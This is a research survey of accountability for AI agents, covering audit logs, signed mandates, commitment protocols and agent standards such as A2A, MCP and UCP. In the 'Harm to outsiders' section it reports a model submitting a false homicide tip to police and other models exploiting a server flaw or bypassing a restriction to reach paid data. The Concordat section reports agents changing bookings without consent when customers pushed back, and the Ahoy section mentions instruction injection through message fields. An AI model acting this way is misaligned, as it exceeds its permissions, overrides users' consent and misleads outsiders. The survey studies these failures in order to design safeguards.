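An audit can have three outcomes: the agent complied, it violated the rule, or compliance is undecidable. Nian and colleagues prove that if a rule depends on a field the log format leaves out, the outcome is always undecidable, however many events the log contains. For example, no one can check a rule that a user must approve each payment if the log has no field for approvals. They admit the result is not deep, but it is easy to forget when designing a log. They leave open how to distinguish a step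 that didn't happen from one that nobody recorded, and suggest that logs may need explicit markers for the start and end of each phase.

Reported tests of Aegis suggest that good records can be kept with little delay. The program intercepts an agent's tool calls before they run, allows each call, blocks it or refers it to a person, and writes a signed, hash-chained record of the decision. Over 1,000 calls, it added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, and no more than 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of calls. These delays are negligible compared with the 1 to 30 seconds a language model typically takes to respond. Aegis also blocked all 48 attacks in a curated set, with false alarms on 1.2% of 500 harmless calls.

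These records identify the agent that made a call but only partly show who delegated the task to it. If a merchant's agent asks a second agent to arrange a delivery, and the second agent books the wrong courier, the log may not show where the instruction came from.

Nian and colleagues also tested what an auditor can recover from the final text alone when the logs are missing. Each agent's choice of words carries a faint statistical signal that an auditor with the right keys can use to work out who wrote which passage. In teams of four to six agents, the method attributed 82% to 87% of tokens (short pieces of text) to the correct agent.

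In a harder test with all identity information removed, the score fell to between 21.5% and 24.5%, compared with 0% to 4.2% for other methods. Random guessing among four to six agents would be right 17% to 25% of the time. The other methods scored well below that, which suggests the score may be stricter than a simple share of correct guesses. If it isn't, the method did no better than chance. Even when the method works, it shows only who wrote what, and an auditor can't use it to check a rule or repair an altered record.

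Nian and colleagues tested only their own tools and have not yet fully audited a running system. They also list as an open problem how several firms could reach a joint verdict from their separate logs, so their work doesn't yet replace the pooling of logs that the fish-market bidders needed.

### Mandato and the principal's signature

A principal shown a signed record of what its agent did may reply that the agent had no authority to do it. Racioppi (2026), in *Mandato*, proposes that the principal sign a mandate in advance. The mandate lists the tools the agent may use, the limits on each tool, the conditions that apply, and how long the mandate is valid. A customer's mandate might let an agent make payments of up to $50 by itself and up to $200 with the customer's confirmation, with a maximum total of $500 a month.

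A proxy between the agent and its tools checks every call against the mandate. It permits the call, refers it to a person or denies it, and anything the mandate doesn't cover is denied. The check follows fixed rules and involves no language model. An agent can pass authority to another agent if the principal allows it, but never more than it has. The proxy records each decision and the reasons for it in a hash-chained log, with regular outside timestamps. Because the principal has signed the mandate, the principal can't easily deny having authorised a payment within the mandate's limits.

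Mandato is still under construction, and Racioppi reports no test results. The evaluation plan calls for an added delay of at most 5% of a tool's median running time for 95% of the calls that need no confirmation, and for every call to appear in the log even if parts of the proxy crash. The Aegis timings suggest that the delay target is realistic for slow tools, but not for a tool that responds in a few milliseconds.

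Racioppi acknowledges that whoever operates the proxy could suppress records before the next outside timestamp, and suggests shorter intervals between timestamps or a second signatory. Mandates limit an agent's authority but don't ensure good judgment, so an agent can pay $50 for a worthless book and stay within its mandate.

A mandate is a permission that the principal gives to its own agent, so it doesn't show what the agent owes anybody else. Bob still needs the messages and their meanings to show that Alice owes a book.

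### When the courier fails

The debtor of a violated commitment is not always the one who caused the violation. Suppose a merchant hires a courier, and the two make these commitments:

C(merchant, customer, pay, deliver before day 15)

C(courier, merchant, fee, deliver before day 15)

The customer pays on day 8. On day 9 the merchant pays the courier's fee and hands over the parcel, which the courier then loses. On day 15 both commitments are violated. The merchant has breached its commitment to the customer even though it did everything it could, and the courier has breached its commitment to the merchant. The customer has no claim on the courier, because the courier never committed to the customer.

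The merchant chose the courier and can demand compensation from it, so holding the merchant responsible is less harsh than it may seem. The customer had no say in the choice and may not know who the courier was. If the merchant had instead delegated its commitment to the courier, and the courier had agreed, the courier would owe the delivery to the customer directly.

The wording of the consequent also matters. In the running example, the merchant commits to ship, so it complies by handing the parcel to the courier. If the courier then loses the parcel, the customer has paid and received nothing, but the merchant has violated no commitment.

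When the commitment is to deliver, a missing parcel can have several explanations that look identical to the customer:

| What happened | Merchant's commitment to the customer | Courier's commitment to the merchant |
|---|---|---|
| The courier lost the parcel | Violated | Violated |
| The merchant never paid the courier's fee | Violated | Expired |
| The parcel arrived and the customer denies it | Discharged | Discharged |

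*Detecting exceptions in commitment protocols* (Kafalı and Yolum, 2010) gives the customer a way to start investigating. An agent normally knows only its own part of a protocol, so the customer can't see what the merchant and the courier have agreed. In Kafalı and Yolum's method, the customer generates commitments that might exist between the others, such as one from the courier to the merchant, and asks them to confirm. They built a program for this and tested it on a delivery scenario.

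Kafalı, Toni and Torroni (2011), in *Collaborative Diagnosis of Exceptions to Contracts*, turn the questions into a dialogue with three message types. "Explain" asks why something is the case, "justify" gives a reason, and "rebut" gives a reason to think it is not the case. In their example, a customer asks a bookstore why a book has not been delivered, and the bookstore passes the question to the deliverer. The deliverer finds evidence in its surroundings, such as a signed delivery sheet, and replies that it did deliver the book. The bookstore forwards this rebuttal to the customer.

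An unfulfilled commitment by the deliverer would point to the deliverer as the cause of the failed delivery, while an unpaid delivery fee would explain why it never set out. The merchant breaches its commitment to the customer in either case, but it can recover its loss from the deliverer only in the first.

The bookstore dialogue ends with a customer who has no book and a deliverer who has a signed delivery sheet. Perhaps a neighbour signed it, or one of the two is lying. The agents move on to compensation only after they agree on an explanation, and a dishonest deliverer has no reason to agree. A receipt signed with the customer's private key would be better evidence, though the deliverer would have to insist on the signature before handing over the parcel. Kafalı and colleagues describe their framework in a two-page summary without experiments, and leave the treatment of time to future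 work.

### Who must answer, and with what remedy

Cranefield and Oren (2026) argue in *Designing for Accountable Agents* that finding a failure and its cause is only the first step in accountability. Someone must then decide whether to call for an account, hear and question it, judge the conduct, and choose a remedy.

Calling someone to account takes time and may not be worthwhile. In one example, a taxi driver estimates that a trip to the airport will take 20 to 30 minutes, and the taxi arrives 31 minutes late. A passenger who catches the flight will probably let it go, but one who misses an expensive flight may demand compensation. Bob might decide that a $12 book isn't worth the effort of complaining. A monitor that opened a dispute for every violation would take the decision whether to complain away from the creditor.

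The debtor's reasons become relevant when it gives its account. A log of messages can show that the merchant failed to deliver, but an account might include what the merchant knew at the time and which couriers it considered. The merchant has to record this information beforehand, and Cranefield and Oren regard how much an agent should record as an open question. The account also comes from the agent being judged. If the merchant blames the courier, the customer can ask to see the courier's log, but it is harder to check whether the merchant picked the most reliable courier, as it might claim.

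Cranefield and Oren list four kinds of remedy, taken from research on public services. For the missing parcel, they might look like this:

- **Redress:** the merchant sends another copy of the book.
- **Compensation:** the merchant pays for the customer's loss.
- **Sanction:** the marketplace fines or suspends the merchant.
- **Guarantee of non-repetition:** the merchant changes courier or introduces tracking.

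A merchant whose courier failed to deliver should still provide redress, because the customer hasn't received what it paid for. Sanctioning the merchant makes less sense, unless it keeps using couriers it knows are unreliable. Commitments to compensate, such as the refund for late shipment discussed earlier, settle part of this in advance.

Some remedies are appropriate even if nobody is at fault. In a hypothetical earthquake scenario, a robot carrying supplies gives way to a rescue robot, takes another route and meets an obstacle that isn't on its map. The robot had followed a rule not to request a new map until the old one was at least a day old. The human operator lowers the limit to an hour and sends the supplies by drone. The operator also postpones drone maintenance to allow more mapping flights, and this remedy later causes several drones to stop working.

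Cranefield and Oren consider commitments important but not sufficient for accountability, because commitments don't cover the debate or the choice of remedy. Their article sets out a research agenda and includes no working system.

### Sanctions on an agent that owns nothing

According to Cranefield and Oren, a rational agent will devote more resources to tasks for which others could sanction it. This holds only if the agent has something to lose. Many software agents own nothing, so any fine comes out of the principal's money. A bad rating belongs to an account or key, and the principal can run the same program under a new one. The program behaves differently after a sanction only if it takes sanctions into account or somebody changes it.

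An effective sanction therefore has to affect the principal. A marketplace can verify each principal's identity before letting its agents trade, and attach ratings to the principal instead of the agent. It can also require a deposit. A deposit of $500 would cover ten refunds of $50, but not the refunds owed by a merchant that takes a thousand orders and disappears, so the deposit should grow with the value of outstanding orders.

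If the agent acted within a signed mandate, the principal should be responsible for what it did, even if the agent acted foolishly. Responsibility is harder to assign when an agent exceeds its authority, for example by promising a discount the merchant never approved. The merchant should probably still be responsible if the customer had no way of knowing the limit, because the merchant deployed the agent and could have restricted it. Otherwise every customer would have to inspect a mandate before relying on a quote. The merchant can in turn claim against whoever supplied faulty software, just as it can claim against the courier.

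Racioppi models the mandate on Italian civil law, in which an agent acts in the name and on behalf of its principal. But Racioppi says it is not settled doctrine that a mandate to a software agent is such a legal act. Until it is, a marketplace would be wise to state the principal's liability in its own membership terms.

### Harm to outsiders

Agents can also harm people to whom they have no commitment. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which the AI company's Claude models took unintended actions on real websites. In one case, on 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder.

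The model's task was to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected webpages, one of which had a tip form. According to Anthropic's account, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms.

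A violation requires a commitment that one party made to another. The police had not agreed on a protocol with the model or with Anthropic, so there was no commitment C(x, police, r, u) for anyone to violate. A monitor with a complete, signed log of the test would have correctly reported no violations.

The tip itself arguably created a commitment. Singh's dialectical commitments are to the truth of a statement, and the model wrote that it recalled seeing someone in the area. If everybody accepted that sending a tip commits the sender to its truth, the police would be the creditor of a commitment to a false claim. This argument would not cover other cases in Anthropic's report, because they don't depend on a false statement. In those cases, models exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server or got around a restriction to reach paid data.

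Outsiders may also lack the evidence to identify who harmed them. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police learned that an AI model had submitted the tip only when Anthropic told them in October. They then found it in the website's records, where it had been since July, marked as spam and never forwarded.

The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip unacceptable. In Cranefield and Oren's terms, the police were calling for an account. One definition that Cranefield and Oren quote requires only that the other party have an interest in the actions, so accountability need not start from a commitment. Anthropic published its account, said that the cases had minimal impact, and turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring worked. Turning off access was a form of guarantee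 against repetition. However, the police could respond only because Anthropic had come forward.

Agents can also harm outsiders by keeping their commitments. If two merchants commit to each other never to sell a book for less than $12 and both comply, customers pay more. A marketplace could require every member to commit not to fix prices or submit false reports. As the creditor of those commitments, the marketplace could act on a violation, as long as somebody had anticipated the harm and could detect it.

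### When the parties keep a poor agreement

Parties who keep an agreement can still end up with a bad result themselves. Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough*, give the example of two firms whose agents develop software together. A contract can require each agent to contribute, but it can't require high effort if nobody can observe how much effort an agent makes. Both agents may then do as little as the contract allows.

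The argument comes from the economic theory of incomplete contracts. A contract can't distinguish between all the situations that might arise, so it has to group some together and apply the same terms to all of them. Huang and colleagues call a group incontractible if no single combination of actions is best in every situation in it. For example, if a job may turn out to be easy or hard and the contract can't refer to its difficulty, a single deadline will be too generous for an easy job or too strict for a hard one.

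They measure the loss as a cooperation gap:

Δ(M) = E[W*(ω) − W(M, ω)]

Here M is the contract or other set of rules, ω is the situation, and E is the average over all situations. W*(ω) is the highest total benefit the agents could achieve, and W(M, ω) is the highest they can achieve in equilibrium, where no agent can gain by changing only its own action. Huang and colleagues prove that Δ(M) is greater than zero for every M that the contract language allows.

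The proof assumes that, in some situations that can arise, none of the best outcomes is an equilibrium. The gap follows almost immediately from this assumption, so the theorem matters only to the extent that such situations are common. Huang and colleagues think they are pervasive, but accept that the result doesn't apply if a contract can cover everything relevant.

Their experiments provide more direct evidence. Five language models played two games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gains by defecting, whatever the other does. In the Stag Hunt, cooperating benefits a player only if the other player cooperates too. Each player also chose high or low effort, which the contract could not cover. The table shows average efficiency scores, where 100 is the best joint result.

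| Instruction to the agents | Game | No contract | Unenforced contract | Enforced contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise your own payoff | Prisoner's Dilemma | 0 | 10 | 39 |
| Maximise your own payoff | Stag Hunt | 15 | 17 | 32 |
| Neither instruction | Prisoner's Dilemma | 9 | 89 | 87 |
| Neither instruction | Stag Hunt | 28 | 94 | 82 |
| Maximise the group's total | Prisoner's Dilemma | 100 | 100 | 100 |
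| Maximise the group's total | Stag Hunt | 100 | 100 | 98 |

Under enforced contracts, selfish agents cooperated 82% of the time in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 98% of the time in the Stag Hunt, yet their efficiency scores were only 39 and 32. They cooperated as the contract required but put in less effort, which the contract did not cover. In a simpler version where agents did not choose their effort, the difference between selfish and group-minded agents under enforced contracts fell from 60 points or more to 16, which was not statistically significant. This supports the claim that most of the loss came from what the contract left out.

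An unenforced contract raised the scores of agents given neither instruction from 9 to 89 and from 28 to 94, so the large losses under contracts occurred mainly among agents told to be selfish. A trading agent may well be given that instruction, however, since its principal wants a good price.

Huang and colleagues also had agents share a fishing pond and negotiate limits on their catches. The enforced limits were often far stricter than the pond required. When the fish regrew at a known rate, agents caught less in total with enforced contracts than with no contract. They renegotiated in only 12.2% of the rounds in which a contract was provably inefficient. A compliance check would have found no violation, because the fault was in the limits the agents had agreed on.

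Huang and colleagues conclude that developers should build agents that care about others' welfare. One instruction in the prompt was enough to do this in their experiments, but they warn that a single selfish agent can ruin the result for a whole group. They suggest that agents could inspect each other's code before working together. Competing firms are unlikely to allow that, which is why commitment protocols rely on messages. A firm can still make more of its partner's work observable, for example by specifying tests that the software must pass before it counts as delivered.

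## Language models enacting a written protocol

A programmer who uses Azorus writes rules that determine when an agent ships goods or refunds money. A language-model agent has no such rules. Its owner can describe a protocol in the prompt, but the model may misread the description or break the protocol when a customer argues.

One solution is to put ordinary code between the model and the outside world. The code computes which messages or actions are legal at that moment, the model chooses one and fills in the details, and the code checks the result before the agent sends or does anything. A model that reasons badly can still agree to a poor price, but it can't send a message that the protocol rules out.

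### Ahoy

*Ahoy* (Joshi, Singh and Chopra, 2026) applies this design to BSPL, the language for information protocols. The user chooses a protocol and a role, and states a goal in plain language, such as buying an item within a budget. An adapter keeps the agent's log, as it does for hand-programmed agents. Whenever a message arrives or the set of legal messages changes, Ahoy builds a new prompt from the agent's message history, the messages it can now send and the parameters each one needs. The model returns a message with the values filled in, and the adapter validates and sends it.

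The model needs no training on BSPL, because a standing prompt explains the in, out and nil markings in a few lines and includes the protocol with a comment on each message. The user can therefore switch the agent to another protocol without changing code.

Joshi and colleagues tested Ahoy with Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, and report seven runs.

| Run | What the agent did | Model calls | Seconds |
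|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase | Asked for quotes on a pen and took the one for $4 over the one for $5 | 4 | 20 |
| Logistics | Requested labels and wrapping for several orders | 11 | 64 |
| Both at once | Bought three items and arranged their packing | 20 | 70 |
| Urgent purchase | Chose express delivery | 3 | 35 |
| Cheapest purchase | Chose standard delivery | 3 | 35 |
| No delivery preference | Chose standard delivery | 3 | 35 |
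| New request midway | Bought a trolley while also buying a pen | 6 | 14 |

In the third run, the agent was the buyer in the purchase protocol and the merchant in the logistics protocol. It requested quotes for a glass vase, a ceramic plate and a wooden bat, asked for shipping labels in between, and requested wrapping once it had bought the items. The run had 20 messages, ten in each protocol, and no values leaked from one protocol into the other. The adapter rejected no messages in any of the seven runs.

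The seven runs contain only 50 model calls. Even if the calls were independent, 50 without a rejection would be consistent with a true rejection rate of up to about 6%. A rejected message never leaves the agent, so this uncertainty is a smaller weakness than the lack of a baseline. The same model wasn't tested with the protocol but without the list of legal messages, so the runs don't show how much the list helps. Joshi and colleagues leave baselines and tests of other models to future work, and they report no repeated trials of the same scenario.

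The other agents also cooperated throughout. The message history goes into the prompt, so a dishonest seller might put instructions to the model in a field that the seller fills in. BSPL's rules wouldn't stop this, because they depend on which values an agent has, not on what those values contain.

### Legal messages and kept commitments

An agent can follow every message rule in Ahoy's purchase protocol and still behave badly. The buyer needs only the ID, the item and the price to send the message "completed", and it has all three as soon as the quote arrives. It could therefore declare the purchase complete without accepting the offer or receiving anything. Ahoy would then treat the buyer's role as finished, because sending "completed" is the condition for finishing it.

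A seller that receives an acceptance and never instructs the shipper also breaks no rule, because BSPL determines what an agent can send but never requires it to send anything. No one could tell from the messages whether the buyer had paid, because the protocol has no payment message.

A designer who wanted to judge these agents would have to add commitments, such as C(seller, buyer, accept, deliver) with a deadline, and run a monitor on the log that the adapter already keeps. Azorus does this for programmed agents, and Ahoy's design does not seem to prevent it.

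Joshi and colleagues suggest using commitments to decide when an agent should consult its user. The agent would ask before making a new commitment but not before discharging an existing one. For example, a customer's agent would ask before accepting an offer, then pay without asking again. This seems a good default, though an agent should probably also ask before it cancels a commitment or releases a debtor, since the user may lose something in either case.

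### Concordat and the impatient customer

In τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks, the airline's rules require an agent to describe any change to a booking and get an explicit "yes" from the customer before making it. Developers normally put such a rule in the prompt and give the model every tool on every turn. Sikaroudi (2026), in *Concordat*, instead withholds the tools for changing bookings until the customer has said yes.

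The idea comes from session types, which programming-language researchers use to describe a conversation as a type, such as "send an integer, receive a boolean, end". A compiler can then check that each program in the conversation follows its part. A related idea, typestate, makes an object's available operations depend on its state. No compiler can check a language model this way, so Concordat enforces the protocol while the model runs.

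A Concordat protocol is a tuple:

P = (S, A, s₀, F, δ)

Here S is a set of states, A a set of actions, s₀ the initial state and F the set of final states. The function δ gives the states that an action can lead to from a given state. For example, a refund agent might have to verify the customer's identity, propose a refund, and then wait for a person to approve it. At each step, the model receives only the tools that δ allows in the current state. If it calls another tool, the code returns an error instead of running it.

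Like Yolum's design-time checks, Concordat looks for dead ends before any agent runs. It rejects a protocol if any state is one that no agent can reach or has no path to a final state. It also rejects a specialised version of an agent that takes a forbidden shortcut, such as a refund agent that can pay without approval.

Hiding tools caused an unexpected problem in the first live run. The model treated an earlier result as unreliable because the tool that had produced it was no longer on the list. Sikaroudi then explained in the prompt that the list of tools can change, and added the currently allowed actions to the end of each tool result.

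For the main experiment, Sikaroudi used τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, in which a second language model plays the customer. The protocol had two states. Lookup tools were available in both, but tools that change bookings were available only after a customer message containing "yes", "yep" or "yeah". Any other customer message made them unavailable again. Sikaroudi told the simulated customers to resist the first request for confirmation with words like "just do it and stop asking", and to say yes only if the agent asked again.

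| Model | Agent | Tasks passed | Runs with an unconfirmed change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Standard | 112 of 128 | 29 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Concordat | 105 of 128 | 0 |
| gpt-4.1 | Standard | 20 of 50 | 13 |
| gpt-4.1 | Concordat | 22 of 50 | 0 |

The zeros are guaranteed by the design, as Sikaroudi acknowledges, because the same keyword test both unlocks the tools and counts the violations. The standard agents broke a rule stated in their prompt in about a quarter of runs, which is more informative. When customers cooperated, neither agent broke the rule, and each passed 44 of the 50 tasks with Haiku.

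The benchmark's scoring missed most of these violations. In the first Haiku run under pressure, 8 of the 13 tasks with an unconfirmed change got full marks, because τ-bench mainly checks whether the database ends up in the right state. Other violations did damage. In one gpt-4.1 task, a customer who wanted to downgrade a family's flights told the agent to stop asking, and the agent created a new booking the customer had never requested.

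The differences in tasks passed are not statistically significant. Haiku passed 13 runs with the standard agent that it failed with the Concordat agent, and in 11 of these the Concordat agent had transferred the customer to a human after repeated refusals. Sikaroudi then added three sentences telling the agent that resistance was neither a confirmation nor a reason to transfer. The gpt-4.1 runs used these new instructions, and in them the Concordat agent transferred 7 customers, compared with 11 for the standard agent. Since both the model and the instructions changed, the improvement can't be credited to the instructions alone.

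Enforcement cost little. In the first Haiku run under pressure, the Concordat agent cost $1.64 and the standard agent $1.76, probably because the Concordat agent sent fewer tool descriptions to the model. With gpt-4.1, enforcement raised the cost from $3.13 to $3.47 because the conversations were longer.

The keyword test is a weak check for consent. Sikaroudi notes that it would accept "yes, but not that one". It would also accept a "yes" to a different question, such as whether the customer has a booking number, and then let the model make any change. One fix, suggested by Cupid's approach to matching, is to give each proposed change its own ID and run the tool only if the customer has confirmed that ID. The confirmation button that Sikaroudi recommends could carry this ID.

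The experiment covers one domain and two models, neither among the strongest available. Claude Opus 5.5, a larger model, made no unconfirmed changes in 20 tasks, but the customers in those tasks were cooperative. Stronger models may resist pressure better, and testing this would take few resources.

### How session types differ from commitments

A session type specifies which actions are possible at each point in a conversation, while a commitment specifies what one party owes another. Concordat stops the airline's agent from changing a booking before the customer agrees, but it doesn't require the agent to make the change afterwards. The checks on the protocol ensure that the agent can always reach a final state, but they don't ensure that it will reach one.

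The confirmation rule resembles the ordering rules in 2CL and, like them, has no debtor. If the gate fails and the agent changes a booking without consent, the airline has a software fault, but the protocol doesn't define anything that the airline owes the customer. The airline could put the rule inside a commitment, as Marengo and colleagues propose:

C(airline, customer, true, confirm before change)

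The customer could then use the log of the conversation to show a violation.

### Checking before sending and judging afterwards

A check before sending and a judgment from the log catch different faults. Suppose a merchant's agent goes wrong in one of these ways:

| Fault | Check before sending | Judgment from the log |
|---|---|---|
| It sends a message that the protocol rules out | Prevents it | Reports it afterwards |
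| It takes a payment and never ships | Can't prevent it | Reports it once the deadline has passed |
| It offers a discount that the merchant never approved | Prevents it if the code contains a price limit | Shows what the merchant now owes |
| It announces a shipment that never left | Can't prevent it without access to warehouse records | Shows the claim, but not that it was false |

Prevention is better for actions that are hard to undo, such as making payments and deleting bookings. But it can't deal with omissions, because withholding some tools doesn't make an agent use the others. The most common worry in a sale is that the merchant won't ship or refund, so customers also need deadlines and a log.

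The two methods also serve different people. The principal installs the gate in its own agent, and a counterparty usually can't tell whether the gate is running. Ahoy's adapter could serve as the proxy that Venkatraman and Singh assumed, but a dishonest merchant can switch it off. The customer can still judge the merchant by its messages, whatever software produced them.

### GenCoord and commitments between cooperating agents

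*GenCoord* (Zhu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) represents commitments while the agents run, which neither Ahoy nor Concordat does. Its agents work together in pairs in the video game Minecraft. In one example, agent A can see an order for a crafting table, and agent B can see which of them is supposed to make it. A should hand over planks if B is to make the table, or the finished table if A is to make it.

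Each agent's model writes a proposal that contains its own steps and the steps it wants its partner to take. Code then checks that the two agents' plans agree about what changes hands and that no steps wait for each other in a circle. If the plans fit, the code creates two commitments. When B is to make the table, they are:

C(A, B, true, B receives the planks)

C(B, A, B receives the planks, the table is in the order chest)

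A owes B the planks unconditionally, but B owes A the table only after receiving them, so if A never delivers, B has violated nothing. The code checks the agents' inventories to confirm the handover and records it as an event, so the handover still counts after B has used up the planks.

In GenCoord, the model writes its proposal freely in a compact notation called Short DSL, rather than choosing from a list of legal messages, and the code then accepts or refuses it. A complete proposal includes the partner's steps, so the partner can carry them out with ordinary code, without a model call to interpret the message. A partner with conflicting information can reject the proposal or make a counteroffer.

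Zhu and colleagues compared Short DSL with other ways of reaching the same agreement. They used a small local model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, that they had trained for the task, and a hosted DeepSeek model that they gave only instructions and examples. The times in the table come from smaller samples than the success counts.

| Model | Communication | Tasks completed | Tokens written | Median seconds to a commitment |
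|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local | Short DSL | 128 of 128 | 79 | 2.27 |
| Local | JSON, a standard data format | 128 of 128 | 268 | 7.07 |
| Local | Free-form messages | 128 of 128 | 266 | 7.13 |
| DeepSeek | Short DSL | 768 of 768 | 100 | 4.38 |
| DeepSeek | Dialogue | 766 of 768 | 276 | 5.52 |

Short DSL is clearly faster, but these results provide little evidence about the value of commitments. The JSON messages had the same fields as the Short DSL ones but were about as slow as free-form messages, so most of the local time saving came from writing shorter messages. Even the free-form agents turned their conversations into structured agreements before acting, and no comparison included agents without commitments.

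A further experiment varied how much work each commitment covered. On types of task missing from the training data, agents that committed to several steps at once succeeded 98.1% of the time, compared with 91.3% for agents that committed to one step at a time. The multi-step agents also made about a third fewer decisions. However, the game world didn't change while the agents worked, and a long commitment would be harder to keep if it did.

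Zhu and colleagues separately record whether the agents fulfilled their commitments and whether they did the original task. In one test, they gave DeepSeek the wrong information about who should make the table. The agents formed 403 commitments in 480 trials and fulfilled every one, but never did the original task. With correct information, 419 of 480 trials succeeded. When agents worked from written descriptions of the task, there were 2,198 failures after a commitment had formed, and in 2,181 of them the agents had fulfilled the wrong commitment. A compliance check alone would have counted all 2,181 as successes.

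Zhu and colleagues tested only pairs of agents with a shared goal and reliable messages. Their code could also read both agents' inventories. A merchant and a customer have no such shared view, so a marketplace would have to rely on receipts or reports from couriers.

### What current agent standards record

Companies have adopted other standards for connecting agents. The three most relevant here are Agent2Agent (A2A), the Model Context Protocol (MCP) and the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP).

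A2A lets one agent hand a task to another. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, a task in version 1.0 is always in one of nine states. Google Cloud's *REST Resource*, a reference page for developers, lists states that include submitted, working, input required, completed, failed, cancelled and rejected. These states describe the progress of the work, but not whether an agent owed the result to anybody, or by when. A task could be marked "failed", for example, whether the agent had promised the result or only agreed to try.

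MCP connects a model to tools such as databases and search engines. According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) team, developers download its main software kits almost half a billion times a month. The July 2026 release removed sessions from the protocol, so each request is now self-contained and any server can answer it. To link two calls, the server can issue an identifier that the model passes back in the later call. The identifier works much like a key in BSPL, but each developer has to design it. A tool can also pause partway to ask the user for confirmation. Supabase, a database company, plans to use this feature before a query deletes data. The announcement does not cover what the tool's owner and the user then owe each other.

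The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), which covers shopping by agents, comes much closer. Its documentation describes the seller as typically the "Merchant of Record", which keeps financial liability for the sale. In the current specification, dated 25 August 2026, an order can contain "expectations", which UCP's *Order Capability* defines as promises to the buyer about when and how items will arrive. A separate log records events such as shipment and delivery. Google's *Order lifecycle implementation* (2026), a guide to the January version, describes each package as "a distinct fulfillment commitment".

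A program still can't use an expectation to establish a violation. The delivery time is free text, such as "Arrives in 5-8 business days", and the only date field gives the earliest time the merchant can fulfil the order. The merchant can also change an expectation after the sale. Suppose it promises on Monday that a parcel will arrive in 2–3 business days, then on Thursday changes this to 7–10 days. The order shows only the current promise, so on Friday the parcel doesn't appear to be late.

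The merchant has to sign each update it sends to the customer's platform, so the platform could prove what the merchant promised on Monday if it had kept the update. But the specification advises platforms to discard order data once they no longer need it for active purchases. Cupid doesn't have this problem because it works from the original messages.

The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) is stricter about the terms of purchase. Under its optional *AP2 Mandates Extension*, the merchant signs the checkout, including the items and the total price. The designers describe the merchant's side as "signed checkout commitments". The platform then returns a signed mandate showing that the user approved those exact terms, which either side can use as evidence months later. A checkout also expires, by default six hours after it is created.

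This is close to a commitment to sell at a stated price if the customer completes the purchase in time. However, the merchant compares the mandate with the current state of the checkout before completing the sale, and could apparently refuse if it had changed the price in the meantime. The specification doesn't say that the merchant would then owe the customer anything. The signatures show what each side agreed to, but neither side's software computes whether the other has kept to it.

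### Is a simple standard enough?

Joshi and colleagues criticise all three standards. They argue that A2A reduces all communication to one kind of act, delegation, and that an agent can't simply delegate a task to another that answers to a different principal. They consider MCP suitable for calling tools but not for communication between agents. They say UCP has no formal specification and allows only requests and responses. Chopra's *Norms and declarative protocols ↦ Multiagentic AI* contrasts the "hard guardrails" of formal protocols with the "soft guardrails" of current agentic AI, which relies on natural language.

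The criticism of A2A is partly fair. None of A2A's task states connects a task to an obligation, so each application has to define that connection itself. But an agent can reject an A2A task, so it keeps some autonomy. A2A messages can also carry application-specific content, and UCP uses A2A as one of its transports. The meaning of a quote or an order can therefore be defined in a layer above A2A, much as commitments are defined in a layer above BSPL.

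Simple delegation is often enough. When one company owns both agents, it can retry a failed task without working out which agent broke a commitment, so writing commitments would be wasted effort. Stateless requests are also easier to serve at scale than conversations whose history every server must know. Developers can use commitments and keep this advantage if each agent keeps its own log, but the advantage helps explain why they prefer the simpler design.

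Natural language also has advantages. Two agents can discuss something no protocol designer anticipated, and their owners don't have to agree on a formal vocabulary first. DeepSeek's dialogues in GenCoord completed almost every task, although they took longer. But those agents shared a goal, while parties to a sale often have reasons to challenge a rule. In Concordat's tests, the plain-language rule worked until a customer challenged it.

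UCP would need few changes to support commitments in sales between strangers. It already identifies the merchant and the order, and records shipments and deliveries with their times. But it has no field for the latest delivery date, so software first has to interpret a phrase like "Arrives in 5-8 business days" and decide which day to count from. If UCP added that field and kept every version of a promise, a customer's agent could run a Cupid query for late parcels. The customer would still depend on the merchant's delivery records unless the courier or the customer could add their own.

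## Checking promises that language models make in plain language

A delivery promise in the Universal Commerce Protocol is free text, but it has its own field in the order. A chat has no such field, and a merchant's agent might simply write "No problem, I'll get the figs out to you this week." Before anyone can check that promise, somebody has to decide whether the sentence creates a commitment, who owes what to whom, and when "this week" ends. The customer's agent and the marketplace could decide differently and reach opposite verdicts from the same logs.

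### Finding the commitment in the text

Researchers first tried this on human writing. *Smart To-Do* (2020) describes a classifier that looks for email sentences in which the sender promises to do something. Of the sentences it picked out, 86% were commitments (its precision), and it found 84% of all the commitments (its recall). The three people who labelled the examples sometimes disagreed. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.694, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

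A checker also has to get the roles right. *Extracting Norms from Contracts Via ChatGPT* (2024) reports that early prompts often produced the right parties in the wrong roles, because the prompts did not specify who owes whom. If a program makes this mistake with C(merchant, customer, pay, ship), the monitor will flag the customer for failing to ship.

The detector in *Empty Commitments*, the 2026 study of promises by language-model agents, follows written rules about which sentences count:

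| Sentence | Treatment |
|---|---|
| "I'll remind you tomorrow" | A commitment |
| "Once you send the file, I'll review it" | A commitment, but counted separately because it waits for the user's next message |
| "Want me to draft it?" | An offer, also counted separately |
| "I can set reminders" | Not a commitment, only a statement of ability |
| "Let me check that", followed by a tool call | Not a commitment, only a description of current work |
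| A promise in an email drafted for the user | Not the agent's own commitment |

Other reasonable rules for what counts as a promise give very different answers. The researchers' detector found only 20% of the sentences that people had labelled "commissive" in an existing set of conversations, mainly because that label also covers accepting an offer and acting within the conversation. Two parties who want to hold each other to chat messages therefore need to agree on the rules beforehand, as they would for a protocol's messages.

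### Impossible promises, broken promises and false reports

A customer who asks for a reminder and never gets one can't tell from the chat what went wrong.

| What went wrong | Example | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| The promise was impossible | The agent promises a reminder but runs only when somebody writes to it | A list of the agent's tools and of when it runs |
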